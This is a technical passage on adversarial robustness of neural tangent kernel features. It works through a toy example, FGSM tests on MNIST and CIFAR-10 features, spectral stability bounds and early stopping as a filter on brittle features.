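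where $x^{(k)}$ is coordinate $k$ and each term is one kernel feature. On every input each feature outputs either $0.5$ or $-0.5$. Three of the four have the correct sign, so the sum always has size $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$ and matches the label exactly. Each feature alone is right on three inputs out of four.

If an adversary can change every coordinate by up to 0.2, the largest shift in each output is 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, because the model is linear.

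| Classifier | Eigenvalue | Weight | Clean accuracy | Size of output | Largest shift | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Feature 3 | 0.04 | 5 | 75% | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Feature 4 | 0.01 | 10 | 75% | 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| Full model | – | – | 100% | 1 | 3.25 | 0% |

Features 1 and 2 are robust, and features 3 and 4 are useful but non-robust, under both the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues and those of Tsilivis and Kempe. On clean inputs, all four have the same accuracy, label weight and output size. They differ only in how far a small change to the input moves them. Features 3 and 4 account for 3 of the 3.25 units by which the adversary can shift the full model's output, and this is enough to make the model wrong on every input.

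If we lower the adversary's limit to 0.07 per coordinate, features 1, 2 and 3 keep their 75% accuracy and only feature 4 fails. The full model's accuracy still falls to 0%, because its output shifts by $0.07 \times 16.25 \approx 1.14$, which exceeds 1. The shifts in the first three features are too small to flip any of them, but they add to the shift in the fourth. A model can therefore be less robust than most of its features, and averaging the features' robust accuracies does not give the model's.

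We can also compute the split of the loss gradient in the example. At $x_1$, features 1, 2 and 3 are right and have $\alpha_i = \sigma(-1)/\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.71$, while feature 4 is wrong and has $\alpha_4 = \sigma(-1)/\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.43$. Drawn as a four-pixel image, each feature is a single lit pixel. The gradient of the full model has brightnesses in the ratio 0.25 to 1 to 5 to 10, so the fourth pixel is the brightest. The FGSM perturbation changes all four pixels by 0.2, so its appearance doesn't reveal that most of the damage comes from the last two.

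In this example, the weights rise as the eigenvalues fall. Lim and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion for linear networks, namely that features with large eigenvalues have more influence on the trained model. They assume that the data form round clusters and that each cluster belongs to one class. When the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are perpendicular to one another, the feature along $\mu_k$ has a weight of size

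$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in that cluster and $\bar{\sigma}^2$ is the average variance within clusters. The denominator is the feature's eigenvalue. Take two clusters with centres of length 1, one holding 90% of the data and the other 10%, and a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so the larger cluster has the greater influence. Without any variance, both weights would be 1, whatever the shares.

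The two results differ because the eigenvalues are large for different reasons. Lim and colleagues compare centres of similar length, so a large eigenvalue means that many inputs share the pattern. In the four-point example, every pattern is equally common, and a large eigenvalue means that the pattern spans a large range of input values, so a small weight produces the same output. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this second effect as a limitation, because lengthening a cluster's centre raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight. A large eigenvalue alone therefore does not show how much a feature contributes to the prediction.

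## Which features survive perturbation

Tsilivis and Kempe tested kernel features on real images, attacking one feature at a time. They used the tangent kernels of seven very wide networks, with formulas from the software library Neural Tangents. Five of the networks have one to five layers and are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The other two have one and two layers and are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The test required no training, because the kernel formula gives the fully trained network's prediction.

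For each kernel, they computed the Gram matrix of the training images, found its eigenvectors and built the features $f_i$. They then ran each feature as a classifier on held-out images. Its accuracy there is an estimate of its usefulness $\rho$. To estimate its robustness $\gamma$, they attacked every held-out image with FGSM, using the gradient of that feature alone. With two classes, the attacked image is

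$$\tilde{x}_i = x - y\,\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x f_i(x)\right).$$

Each feature gets its own perturbation, so a test of 100 features attacks every image in 100 different ways.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes | Ten digits | Cars and aeroplanes |
| Images in the Gram matrix | 50,000 or 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attack limit $\epsilon$ | 0.3 | 8/255 (about 0.03) |
| Accuracy a useful feature must exceed | 0.1 | 0.5 |
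| Kernels plotted | Fully connected, 1–5 layers | Fully connected, 1–5 layers; convolutional, 1 and 2 layers |

The sample size for MNIST is uncertain because Tsilivis and Kempe give 50,000 in the main text and 10,000 in their supplement. The plots probably use 10,000, since their description gives that figure. The discrepancy is unlikely to change the pattern, because even the smaller sample should give a good estimate of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

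### Reading the plots

For each kernel, Tsilivis and Kempe plot the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues as dots, with robust accuracy on the horizontal axis and clean accuracy on the vertical axis. In the main plots, larger and darker dots represent features with larger eigenvalues.

An adversary can always leave an image unchanged, so the worst permitted change cannot raise a feature's accuracy. The dots should therefore lie on or above the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, and a dot's height above the diagonal shows how much accuracy the attack removes. Dots in the upper left are useful non-robust features, and dots close to the diagonal and above the usefulness threshold are features that the attack barely affects.

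Coloured boxes in the plots mark the regions of useful and robust features. Tsilivis and Kempe call these boxes arbitrary and intend them only as a visual aid, so the boxes are not evidence of a natural boundary between two kinds of feature. The position of a dot also depends on the attack limit, and the plots use only one limit per dataset. In the four-point example, lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.07 turned one brittle feature into a robust one.

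The useful MNIST features fall in a narrow range, from 0.1 to about 0.2, which is the maximum for a feature that can predict only two of the ten digits. Such a feature misclassifies images of the other eight digits even before the attack, so they contribute nothing to either score.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier that always answers "car" is right on half of the images, and no attack can change that because its output never changes. In Tsilivis and Kempe's supplementary plots for CIFAR-10, the scale for robust accuracy ends at about 0.6, so even the most robust features beat this classifier by only about ten percentage points under attack. A feature with a robust accuracy of 0.2 counts as robust under their weak definition but does far worse than the constant classifier.

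The feature with the largest eigenvalue may give nearly the same answer for every image. In the two-layer kernel given earlier, two images without negative pixel values are never more than 90 degrees apart, so no kernel value is negative. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the top eigenvector of a matrix with only positive entries has entries of a single sign. The corresponding feature adds up positive similarities with weights of that one sign, so it assigns every image to the same class. It scores 50% on clean images and 50% under any attack that keeps the pixel values non-negative, so it is robust but not useful. Centring the pixel values around zero can change this, because some kernel values then become negative. High robust accuracy is informative only for a feature that is also useful on clean images.

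### Where the robust features are

In both datasets and for different kernels, the features with the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first, tend to be robust. Many of the other features in the top 100 predict the label on clean images but lose nearly all their accuracy under attack. These brittle features appear early in the spectrum, since the top 100 are only the first 1% when there are 10,000 training images.

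This is more direct evidence than the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, which left the brittle features implicit in a network's weights. Each kernel feature has an explicit formula, so anyone can evaluate and attack it. Tsilivis and Kempe say that, to their knowledge, the only earlier work to show explicitly that models depend on such features was Goh's, which used simple linear models.

The paper concludes that ordinary networks use both robust and non-robust features. In the kernel setting this follows almost immediately, because the prediction is the sum of all the features and the plots contain both kinds. The plots do not show how much the prediction relies on each kind.

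The plots also leave out the other 9,900 features. Tsilivis and Kempe show a few useful non-robust features from further down the spectrum, and Cagnetta and colleagues reproduce examples that they describe as very accurate. But a few selected examples cannot show how robustness changes over the rest of the spectrum, so there could still be robust features far down.

Some of the features that count as useful may also score above 50% by chance. CIFAR-10's standard test set has 2,000 pictures of cars and aeroplanes. On that many pictures, a feature unrelated to the label scores 50% on average, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. It would score above 50% about half the time, and above 52.2% about one time in forty. A feature with a clean accuracy of 70% is clearly useful, but one just above 50% may not be. Tsilivis and Kempe describe the number of useful non-robust features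 as large without giving a count, and any count would depend on the accuracy threshold chosen.

### What a one-step attack can miss

FGSM can only overstate a feature's robust accuracy, so many useful features would still be brittle under a stronger attack, but some that appear robust under FGSM might not be.

A single-step attack such as FGSM is most likely to fail when a feature's output changes direction within the attack limit. Suppose the output depends on one pixel and rises and falls in a wave that repeats every 0.3 units of brightness. Changing the pixel by 0.15 would reverse the output, but FGSM always moves by the full limit, which is 0.3 on MNIST, and this returns the output to its original value. An FGSM test would therefore wrongly count the feature as robust.

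This kind of error would probably weaken the reported pattern rather than create it. Features with large eigenvalues tend to vary slowly between inputs, so a single FGSM step should be close to the best attack on them. FGSM is most likely to overrate the rapidly varying features with small eigenvalues. If a stronger attack lowered their scores, the gap between them and the features with large eigenvalues would widen.

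Some indirect evidence also suggests that one step is enough. In a separate test, Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the most robust features and attacked the reduced models with perturbations computed from the full kernel. The accuracy curves for FGSM, which takes one step, and ten-step PGD overlap. However, these perturbations were aimed at the full prediction, not at individual features, and the plots of individual features use only FGSM.

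The two datasets are also hard to compare because the MNIST limit is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit and the tasks have different numbers of classes. A lower robust accuracy on MNIST would therefore not show that features of digits are inherently less robust than features of photographs.

### What the features look like

Tsilivis and Kempe visualized the top five features of each of the seven kernels for one photograph of a car by showing each feature's gradient as an image. They found the images fairly consistent across kernels and interpretable. The fourth feature seems to represent the picture's dominant colour, and the fifth to respond to horizontal edges. The useful non-robust features, by contrast, look like random noise to a person.

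For the fully connected kernels, one can work out what these pictures are made of. Such a kernel depends on an input $x$ only through its length and its inner products with the training images. By the chain rule, the gradient of each kernel value has the form

$$\nabla_x \Theta(x, x_j) = a_j\, x_j + b_j\, x,$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are numbers that depend on the lengths of the two images and the angle between them. Substituting this into the formula for the feature's gradient gives

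$$\nabla_x f_i(x) = \frac{v_i^\top Y}{\lambda_i} \left( \sum_{j=1}^n v_{ij}\, a_j\, x_j + \Big(\sum_{j=1}^n v_{ij}\, b_j\Big)\, x \right).$$

Every picture of a feature is therefore a blend of the training images plus some multiple of the image under study. The eigenvector determines much of the blend. If its entries for similar images have the same sign, the blend keeps what those images share, such as a bright sky or a common colour. If the signs are opposite, most of what the images share cancels and the fine differences remain.

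The earlier example with two similar inputs shows both cases. The eigenvector along $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 1.8, adds the two images, while the one along $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 0.2, subtracts one from the other. The difference between two similar photographs has little recognizable content, and a mixture of thousands of such differences would look even more like noise. So a feature can look random to a person and still consist entirely of training images.

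The interpretations of the top features are less secure than the accuracy measurements because they rest on visual impressions, and the comparison across all seven kernels uses a single photograph. Tsilivis and Kempe say only that a feature "seems" to represent colour or edges. One could test these interpretations more directly by changing a picture's colour while leaving its edges alone and recording which features respond.

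### Agreement between architectures

Tsilivis and Kempe report that, within a dataset, the plots change little between architectures, which they take as a sign that the features are universal. Similar features in different architectures would suggest that the features depend more on the data than on the network's design, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples requires.

But the five fully connected kernels are not independent tests, because their Gram matrices are all functions of the same input lengths and inner products. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a result by Bietti and Bach (2021) that fully connected networks of different depths lead to essentially the same learning method in the tangent-kernel limit, so large differences between their features would be surprising.

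The convolutional kernels provide a stronger test because they compare image patches instead of whole images. On CIFAR-10, both convolutional kernels show much the same pattern as the fully connected ones. The MNIST plots cover only fully connected kernels, so the evidence for agreement between convolutional and fully connected architectures comes from the CIFAR-10 images of cars and aeroplanes.

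Tsilivis and Kempe judge the agreement by eye, but kernels with different features can produce similar plots. Two kernels could each have ten robust features and ninety brittle ones, in the same positions on the plot, even if the features responded to different things. The pictures of the top five features are some evidence against this, but only for the top of the spectrum. A direct comparison would measure how much the spaces spanned by the kernels' leading eigenvectors overlap, much as Lin compared eigenvectors with known sines and cosines.

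### Extensions to larger data and trained networks

No one seems to have repeated the usefulness and robustness measurements on larger datasets or newer architectures in 2025 or 2026. The theoretical paper *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes the robustness of ordinarily trained, overfitted tangent-kernel models as "largely unexplored". Several other works extend parts of this research but do not attack individual features.

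Tsilivis and Kempe track the empirical tangent kernels of networks during adversarial training outside the lazy regime. They assume, based on their results for fixed kernels, that the directions with the largest eigenvalues are the robust ones, and do not report a feature-by-feature attack on the empirical kernels. The assumption is plausible, but these kernels change during training, so the fixed-kernel results may not carry over.

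Lin has since examined empirical tangent kernels in two Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One is a one-layer network trained on modular addition, and the other is Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model. The leading groups of eigenvectors line up with known or interpretable features, as they did in her earlier network, which had a very different architecture and training data. These experiments do not test whether those features survive an attack.

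*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) measures the label weights, which Tsilivis and Kempe do not plot. For a convolutional network and for a five-layer fully connected network trained on all of CIFAR-10, the squared label weight falls as the eigenvalue falls. Their logarithms lie close to a straight line, especially among the small eigenvalues. The paper attributes this to the fact that similar inputs usually have similar labels, so the labels contain little of the patterns that separate similar inputs.

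A small label weight $|v_i^\top Y|$ reduces a feature's share in the full prediction without making the feature itself robust. In the linear model, the coefficient along feature $i$'s direction has size $|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. If the squared label weight is proportional to $\lambda_i^a$, this coefficient is proportional to $\lambda_i^{(a-1)/2}$. When $a$ is greater than 1, features with small eigenvalues have small coefficients and each adds little to what an adversary can do, though thousands of these contributions can add up. When $a$ is less than 1, the coefficients grow as the eigenvalues shrink, even though the label weights fall.

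El Harzli and Cuenca Grau (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks*, characterize adversarial examples as inputs that produce near-zero eigenvalues in a trained network's empirical kernel. They use Mercer's theorem, which writes a kernel as a sum of products of eigenfunctions, each multiplied by an eigenvalue. They present this as support for an early conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are extremely rare, even though one lies close to almost every test image.

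This fits the idea that small eigenvalues are associated with vulnerability, but it is not a replication. Tsilivis and Kempe fix the kernel and ask which of its features an adversary can defeat, whereas El Harzli and Cuenca Grau ask which inputs produce near-zero eigenvalues. An empirical kernel is also not necessarily a tangent kernel, since one can build it from a network's activations instead of its weight gradients. Linking the two results would require showing that the inputs El Harzli and Cuenca Grau describe are the ones that defeat the features with small eigenvalues.

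## Why features with large eigenvalues tend to be stable

Four years before Tsilivis and Kempe attacked kernel features, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) used eigenvectors to build functions that resist attack in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*. They ignored the labels and looked for functions that barely change when every input moves by up to $\epsilon$. A constant function never changes, so they also required the values to vary across the data.

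### Stable functions from a graph of distances

Their method turns the dataset into a graph. Each input is a node, and an edge joins two inputs whose distance is at most a threshold $T$. The Laplacian of the graph is a matrix $L$ for which any list $a$ of $n$ numbers satisfies

$$a^\top L a = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (a_i - a_j)^2.$$

The sum is small when neighbouring inputs have similar values. It is zero for a constant list, which is the Laplacian's first eigenvector. The second eigenvector minimizes the sum among lists with mean zero and Euclidean norm 1, and Garg and colleagues use its entries as the values of their feature.

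If each input moves by at most $\epsilon$, the distance between two inputs changes by at most $2\epsilon$. The graph of the perturbed data therefore contains every edge of the graph with threshold $T - 2\epsilon$, and has no edge that is missing from the graph with threshold $T + 2\epsilon$. Let $\mu_k^-$ and $\mu_k^+$ be the $k$-th smallest Laplacian eigenvalues of these two graphs, and let $F(X)$ and $F(X')$ list the feature's values before and after the perturbation. Garg and colleagues prove that, apart from a possible flip of all the signs,

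$$\|F(X) - F(X')\| \le 2\sqrt{2}\, \sqrt{\frac{\mu_2^+ - \mu_2^-}{\mu_3^- - \mu_2^-}}.$$

The bound is small if changing the threshold hardly affects the second eigenvalue and if the third eigenvalue is much larger than the second. Suppose the data form two equal clusters, with distances of at most $4\epsilon$ within a cluster and at least $10\epsilon$ between clusters. With $T = 6\epsilon$, edges join every pair of inputs within a cluster and no pair across clusters, before and after any permitted perturbation. The feature equals $1/\sqrt{n}$ on one cluster and $-1/\sqrt{n}$ on the other, and no such perturbation can change it.

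This graph is closely related to a kernel, because the matrix $A$ with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair is a crude measure of similarity. If every input has the same number $c$ of neighbours, then $L = cI - A$. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of $L$ have the largest eigenvalues of $A$.

However, Garg and colleagues let the adversary move the whole dataset before recomputing the eigenvector, while Tsilivis and Kempe keep the training set fixed and perturb one new image at a time. Garg and colleagues also show that, in certain parameter ranges, if their feature is not robust, then no function that varies enough across the data is robust.

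### A bound for kernel features

For kernel features, a short calculation gives a similar guarantee. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the list of the network's weight gradients at input $x$, so that $\Theta(x, x') = \Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x')$. Putting this into the formula for the extension of an eigenvector gives

$$\phi_i(x) = g_i^\top \Phi(x), \quad \text{with} \quad g_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i} \sum_{j=1}^n v_{ij}\, \Phi(x_j).$$

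The extension is a nonlinear function of $x$ but a linear function of $\Phi(x)$. The length of $g_i$ is the norm of $\phi_i$ in the kernel's function space, and it depends only on the eigenvalue:

$$\|g_i\|^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda_i^2}\, v_i^\top\, \Theta(X, X)\, v_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, then gives

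$$|\phi_i(x + \delta) - \phi_i(x)| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\, \|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x)\|.$$

The last factor is the kernel distance between the original input $x$ and the perturbed input $x' = x + \delta$. Its square is $\Theta(x, x) + \Theta(x', x') - 2\Theta(x, x')$, so computing it requires only the kernel. This distance is the same for every feature, so the bound differs between features only through the eigenvalue.

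To flip a feature's prediction, the attacker must change $\phi_i$ by at least $|\phi_i(x)|$, regardless of the feature's label weight. Let $D$ be the largest kernel distance the attacker can reach. The bound then implies that the attacker can't flip the feature's prediction on training input $x_j$ if $|v_{ij}| > D/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$.

The bound can protect only a limited number of features. The squares of the entries of $v_i$ add up to 1, so a feature protected on a share $s$ of the training inputs must have $\lambda_i > s\, n D^2$. If $\Theta(x_j, x_j)$ has the same value $\tau$ for every training input, the eigenvalues add up to $n\tau$. The bound can then protect fewer than $\tau / (s D^2)$ features on a share $s$ of the inputs, however large the training set is.

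### How smooth the kernel of a ReLU network is

For a linear model, the kernel distance is the ordinary distance $\|\delta\|$. For two-layer networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), Bietti and Mairal (2019) found in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* that the kernel distance has no Lipschitz bound, so it can exceed any fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

The cause is the on-off behaviour of the units. The gradient of a unit's incoming weights is proportional to $x$ while the unit is active and zero while it is not. If the input turns by an angle $\theta$, a share $\theta/\pi$ of randomly initialised units switch on or off, and each switch changes the gradient by an amount that does not shrink with $\theta$. The squared kernel distance therefore grows in proportion to $\theta$, and the distance itself in proportion to $\sqrt{\theta}$. For the kernel with a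 frozen last layer given earlier, two inputs of length 1 have a squared kernel distance of

$$1 - \cos\theta + \frac{\theta}{\pi} \cos\theta \approx \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

Bietti and Mairal prove a weaker form of smoothness for the kernel of a two-layer network in which both layers train:

$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\| \le \sqrt{\min(\|x\|, \|x'\|)\, \|x - x'\|} + 2\|x - x'\|.$$

For inputs of length 1 that are 0.01 apart, the right-hand side is 0.12. Shrinking the perturbation a hundredfold shrinks the right-hand side only about twelvefold, so small perturbations can have disproportionately large effects.

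For a rough estimate on photographs, suppose the pixel values of every training image have a root mean square of 0.5. A change of $8/255$ to every pixel, at right angles to the image, rotates it by about 0.063 radians. With each image scaled to length 1, the frozen-layer kernel has $\tau = 0.5$ and $D^2 \approx 0.022$. At most 22 features can then be protected on every training image, and at most 45 on half of the images. These limits are consistent with a small group of robust features at the top of a spectrum of 10,000, but the bound can't explain a robust feature much further down the spectrum.

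Bietti and Mairal caution that the functions a real, finite-width network computes lie outside the limiting kernel's function space, so they may not be as smooth as the functions in that space. They suggest that this mismatch may be a source of adversarial vulnerability.

### The rate of 1/λ

In *Robust Feature Inference*, which is mostly about a defence, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) also set out to prove what Tsilivis and Kempe had observed. Their Proposition 5.2 states that a permitted perturbation changes the kernel feature $f_i$ by at most a constant times $1/\lambda_i$.

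The proof expands the feature around $x$. The main term is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\, \delta^\top \left(\sum_{j=1}^n v_{ij}\, \nabla_x \Theta(x, x_j)\right) v_i^\top Y.$$

Singh and colleagues bound the remainder by assuming that the kernel's gradient changes smoothly with $x$. They then treat everything except $1/\lambda_i$ as a constant.

But the sum in the brackets also depends on the eigenvector. The combination of the $\Phi(x_j)$ weighted by the eigenvector's entries has length $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which reduces the factor $1/\lambda_i$ to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. In a linear model, $\phi_i(x) = u_i^\top x / \sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so an attacker who moves the input a distance $\|\delta\|$ along $u_i$ changes the output by exactly $\|\delta\| / \sqrt{\lambda_i}$. This attains the norm bound, so no better general rate is possible.

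A rate of $1/\lambda_i$ is still a valid upper bound, but it becomes looser as $\lambda_i$ decreases. For a linear model, the constant must be at least as large as the largest possible sum, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{\lambda_1}/\lambda_i$ per unit of distance. In the four-point example, the bounds for the four features are 0.25, 4, 100 and 400, while their actual weights are 0.25, 1, 5 and 10.

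The smoothness assumption also fails for ReLU kernels, but the norm bound doesn't need it. As a function of $x$, the frozen-layer kernel $\Theta(x, x_j)$ has a cone-like tip where $x$ points in the same direction as the training input $x_j$, and its gradient jumps there.

Another difficulty is that the proposition concerns the absolute change in $f_i$, which includes the label weight. If the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, $Y = X\beta$, then the label weight is $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\, u_i^\top \beta$ and the feature becomes

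$$f_i(x) = (u_i^\top \beta)(u_i^\top x).$$

The eigenvalue no longer appears, so the absolute change need not be smaller for features with large eigenvalues. But relative to the feature's typical output on the training data, the change still scales as $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and accuracy depends on this relative change.

Singh and colleagues checked the proposition on synthetic data with a one-layer linear network. They drew 1,000 inputs with 100 coordinates each from a Gaussian distribution. The variance was 1 in every direction except one, where it was $1 + \sqrt{100/1000} \approx 1.32$. They perturbed the features with limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and plotted how far each feature moved against its eigenvalue. Features with larger eigenvalues moved less, as predicted.

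The test covers only a narrow range of eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory predicts that the variances measured in a sample of data like these lie between about 0.47 and 1.73, so the largest non-zero eigenvalue is less than four times the smallest. The network is also linear, so the test doesn't show how well the proposition describes the kernels of ReLU networks.

### What an upper bound leaves open

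A small upper bound on how much a feature can change shows that the feature is stable. When the eigenvalue is small, the bound is large, but the actual change may be much smaller, so the feature is not necessarily brittle.

In a constructed kernel, $\Phi(x)$ has two entries, $10\,h(x)$ and $0.1\,s(x)$. The function $s$ is $+1$ on one well-separated cluster of inputs and $-1$ on another of equal size, and $h$ varies continuously with mean 0 and mean square 1 within each cluster. The eigenvalues are then $100n$ and $0.01n$. The feature with the smaller eigenvalue is $s(x)/\sqrt{n}$, which no small perturbation can change. But if an attack changes $h$ by 0.05, the norm bound on that feature's change is at least $5/\sqrt{n}$, five times the feature's own size. The bound is this large because it depends on the kernel distance, which includes the change in $h$, but $h$ does not affect this feature.

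The type of attack matters too. In a linear model, an attacker who can change every pixel by $\epsilon$ shifts $\phi_i$ by

$$\frac{\epsilon\, \|u_i\|_1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}},$$

where $\|u_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $u_i$. This sum is 1 if the feature uses a single pixel value and about 55 if it weights all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image equally. A feature that uses one pixel value is therefore as stable as an evenly spread one with an eigenvalue 3,072 times larger. Ranking features by eigenvalue doesn't rank them exactly by robustness, even in a model where the norm bound is otherwise tight.

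Nor does stability make a feature useful, since the bound on $\phi_i$ does not involve the labels. The two clusters in the example of Garg and colleagues might separate pictures taken by day from pictures taken by night, which would not help to tell cars from aeroplanes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a link to the labels, although in their experiments the features carried enough information for accurate classification. (Those experiments used adversarial examples made against other models, and they note that stronger attacks might do more damage.)

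### Why training fits slowly varying functions first

The eigenvalue that appears in the stability bound also sets the speed of learning. With learning rate $\eta$, the multiplier of feature $i$, $1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, reaches one half at time

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\eta \lambda_i},$$

so a feature with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long. A network that trains in the lazy regime therefore tends to acquire its stable features first.

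Tsilivis and Kempe connect this order with experiments by Rahaman and colleagues (2019) and theoretical work by Basri and colleagues (2019), which found that networks fit low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones, and they associate robust features with the low frequencies. Frequency here means how quickly the function's output changes as the whole input changes, not how coarse the patterns within an image are, so a feature that responds to a sharp edge can still be a low-frequency function.

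Bietti and Mairal make the link between frequency and eigenvalue exact for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs lie on a sphere in $p$ dimensions. The eigenfunctions of its kernel are spherical harmonics, which extend sines and cosines from the circle to higher dimensions. Each has a degree $k$ that serves as its frequency, and for large $k$ the eigenvalue falls like $k^{-p}$. (For a network without bias terms, odd degrees from 3 upwards have eigenvalue zero, so the kernel cannot represent them.)

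On a circle, $p = 2$ and the harmonics are $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$. Their steepest slope is $k$. Since the eigenvalue falls like $k^{-2}$, this slope grows like $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, the same rate as in the norm bound. Features with small eigenvalues are brittle here, because every point on the circle is within an angle of $\pi/(2k)$ of a sign change.

The connection between eigenvalue and slope is weaker in higher dimensions. For large $k$, the typical slope of a harmonic still grows like $k$, but $k$ now grows only like $\lambda^{-1/p}$. With $p = 10$, a harmonic whose eigenvalue is 1,000 times smaller takes 1,000 times as long to learn, but its typical slope is only about twice as large.

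The architecture also affects this balance. If only the last layer trains, the kernel distance never exceeds the distance between the inputs, and the eigenvalues fall faster, at least as fast as $k^{-p-2}$. Such a network is smoother but learns high-frequency functions more slowly. Bietti and Mairal describe this as a trade-off between smoothness and the ability to approximate complicated functions.

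Singh and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 covers learning order and robustness together. They take a model $\beta^\top \Phi(x)$ with fixed features $\Phi$ and train its weights by gradient descent from zero. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the average of $\Phi(x_j)\Phi(x_j)^\top$ over the training data, with eigenvalues $\bar\lambda_i = \lambda_i/n$. After $t$ steps, the weights are

$$b^{(t)} = \sum_i \left(1 - (1 - \eta \bar\lambda_i)^t\right) u_i\, u_i^\top \beta,$$

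where $\beta$ now stands for the final weights. This is the step-by-step version of the exponential formula, so directions with large eigenvalues come first. The proposition adds that these directions are robust only if they align with $\beta$.

Alignment matters because Singh and colleagues score the robustness of direction $u_i$ as $\bar\lambda_i (u_i^\top \beta)^2$. For kernel regression, $u_i^\top \beta = v_i^\top Y / \sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so the eigenvalue cancels and the score simplifies to $(v_i^\top Y)^2 / n$, the squared correlation of the kernel feature with the training labels. Nothing in this score measures how far an attack moves the feature. Singh and colleagues derive it from a lower bound that subtracts the same worst-case loss from every feature, so the features that best predict the labels on clean data score highest. The proposition therefore supports the claim about learning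 order more strongly than the claim about robustness.

### Early stopping as a filter

If training stops at time $t$, the multipliers are close to 1 for eigenvalues well above $1/(\eta t)$ and close to 0 for eigenvalues well below it. Stopping early therefore filters the kernel features by eigenvalue. The four-point example, with eigenvalues 16, 1, 0.04 and 0.01 and an attack limit of 0.2 per coordinate, shows the effect on robustness:

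| Training time $\eta t$ | Multipliers of features 1 to 4 | Clean accuracy | Largest shift under attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.39, 0.02, 0.00 | 75% | 0.16 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.11, 0.03 | 100% | 0.41 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70, 0.26 | 100% | 1.47 | 0% |
| End of training | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 3.25 | 0% |

At $\eta t = 3$, features 3 and 4 are still weak but strong enough to correct the inputs on which features 1 and 2 disagree. These corrections leave small margins, so the attack succeeds on two of the four inputs. Further training doesn't improve clean accuracy and makes the model more fragile. Tsilivis and Kempe say this order of learning is why networks appear to trade robustness for accuracy as training progresses.

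The norm calculation also works for the whole prediction. The kernel features are perpendicular in the kernel's function space, so their squared norms add up. Since $(1 - e^{-z})^2 \le z$ for every $z \ge 0$, the prediction at time $t$ satisfies

$$\|f_t\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^n \left(1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\right)^2 \frac{(v_i^\top Y)^2}{\lambda_i} \le \eta t \sum_{i=1}^n (v_i^\top Y)^2 = \eta t\, n$$

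for labels of $\pm 1$. An attack can therefore change the output by at most $\sqrt{n \eta t}$ times the kernel distance, however small some of the eigenvalues are. In the four-point example, the norm is 1.2 at $\eta t = 3$ and 11.2 at the end of training.

### Early stopping when the labels are noisy

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* asks how good early stopping can be compared with any other method. The setting is regression, in which each training label is $Y = f^*(X) + \xi$, the value of an unknown function plus noise. The adversary may move a test input by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$, and the adversarial risk is

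$$R_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\|x' - X\| \le r} \left|\hat{f}(x') - f^*(X)\right|^2\right],$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the trained model and the average covers the training data and the test input.

The paper assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, with a probability density bounded above and below by positive constants. The noise is independent of the inputs, has mean zero and rarely takes extreme values (it is sub-Gaussian). The function $f^*$ belongs to a Sobolev space of smoothness $s$, which roughly means that its first $s$ derivatives have finite average squares, and its norm is at most a fixed constant. The dimension $d$ stays fixed as the number of training inputs $n$ grows. The network is fully connected, with ReLU activations and at least two hidden layers. It is wide enough to stay in the lazy regime, and its output is zero at the start of training.

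Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee a risk that shrinks faster than

$$r^{2\min(1, s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)},$$

up to a constant factor. More data reduces only the second term. The first remains because $f^*$ itself can change between the original and the perturbed input. If $s > d/2$, a network that stops training at time $t^* = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ achieves this optimal rate.

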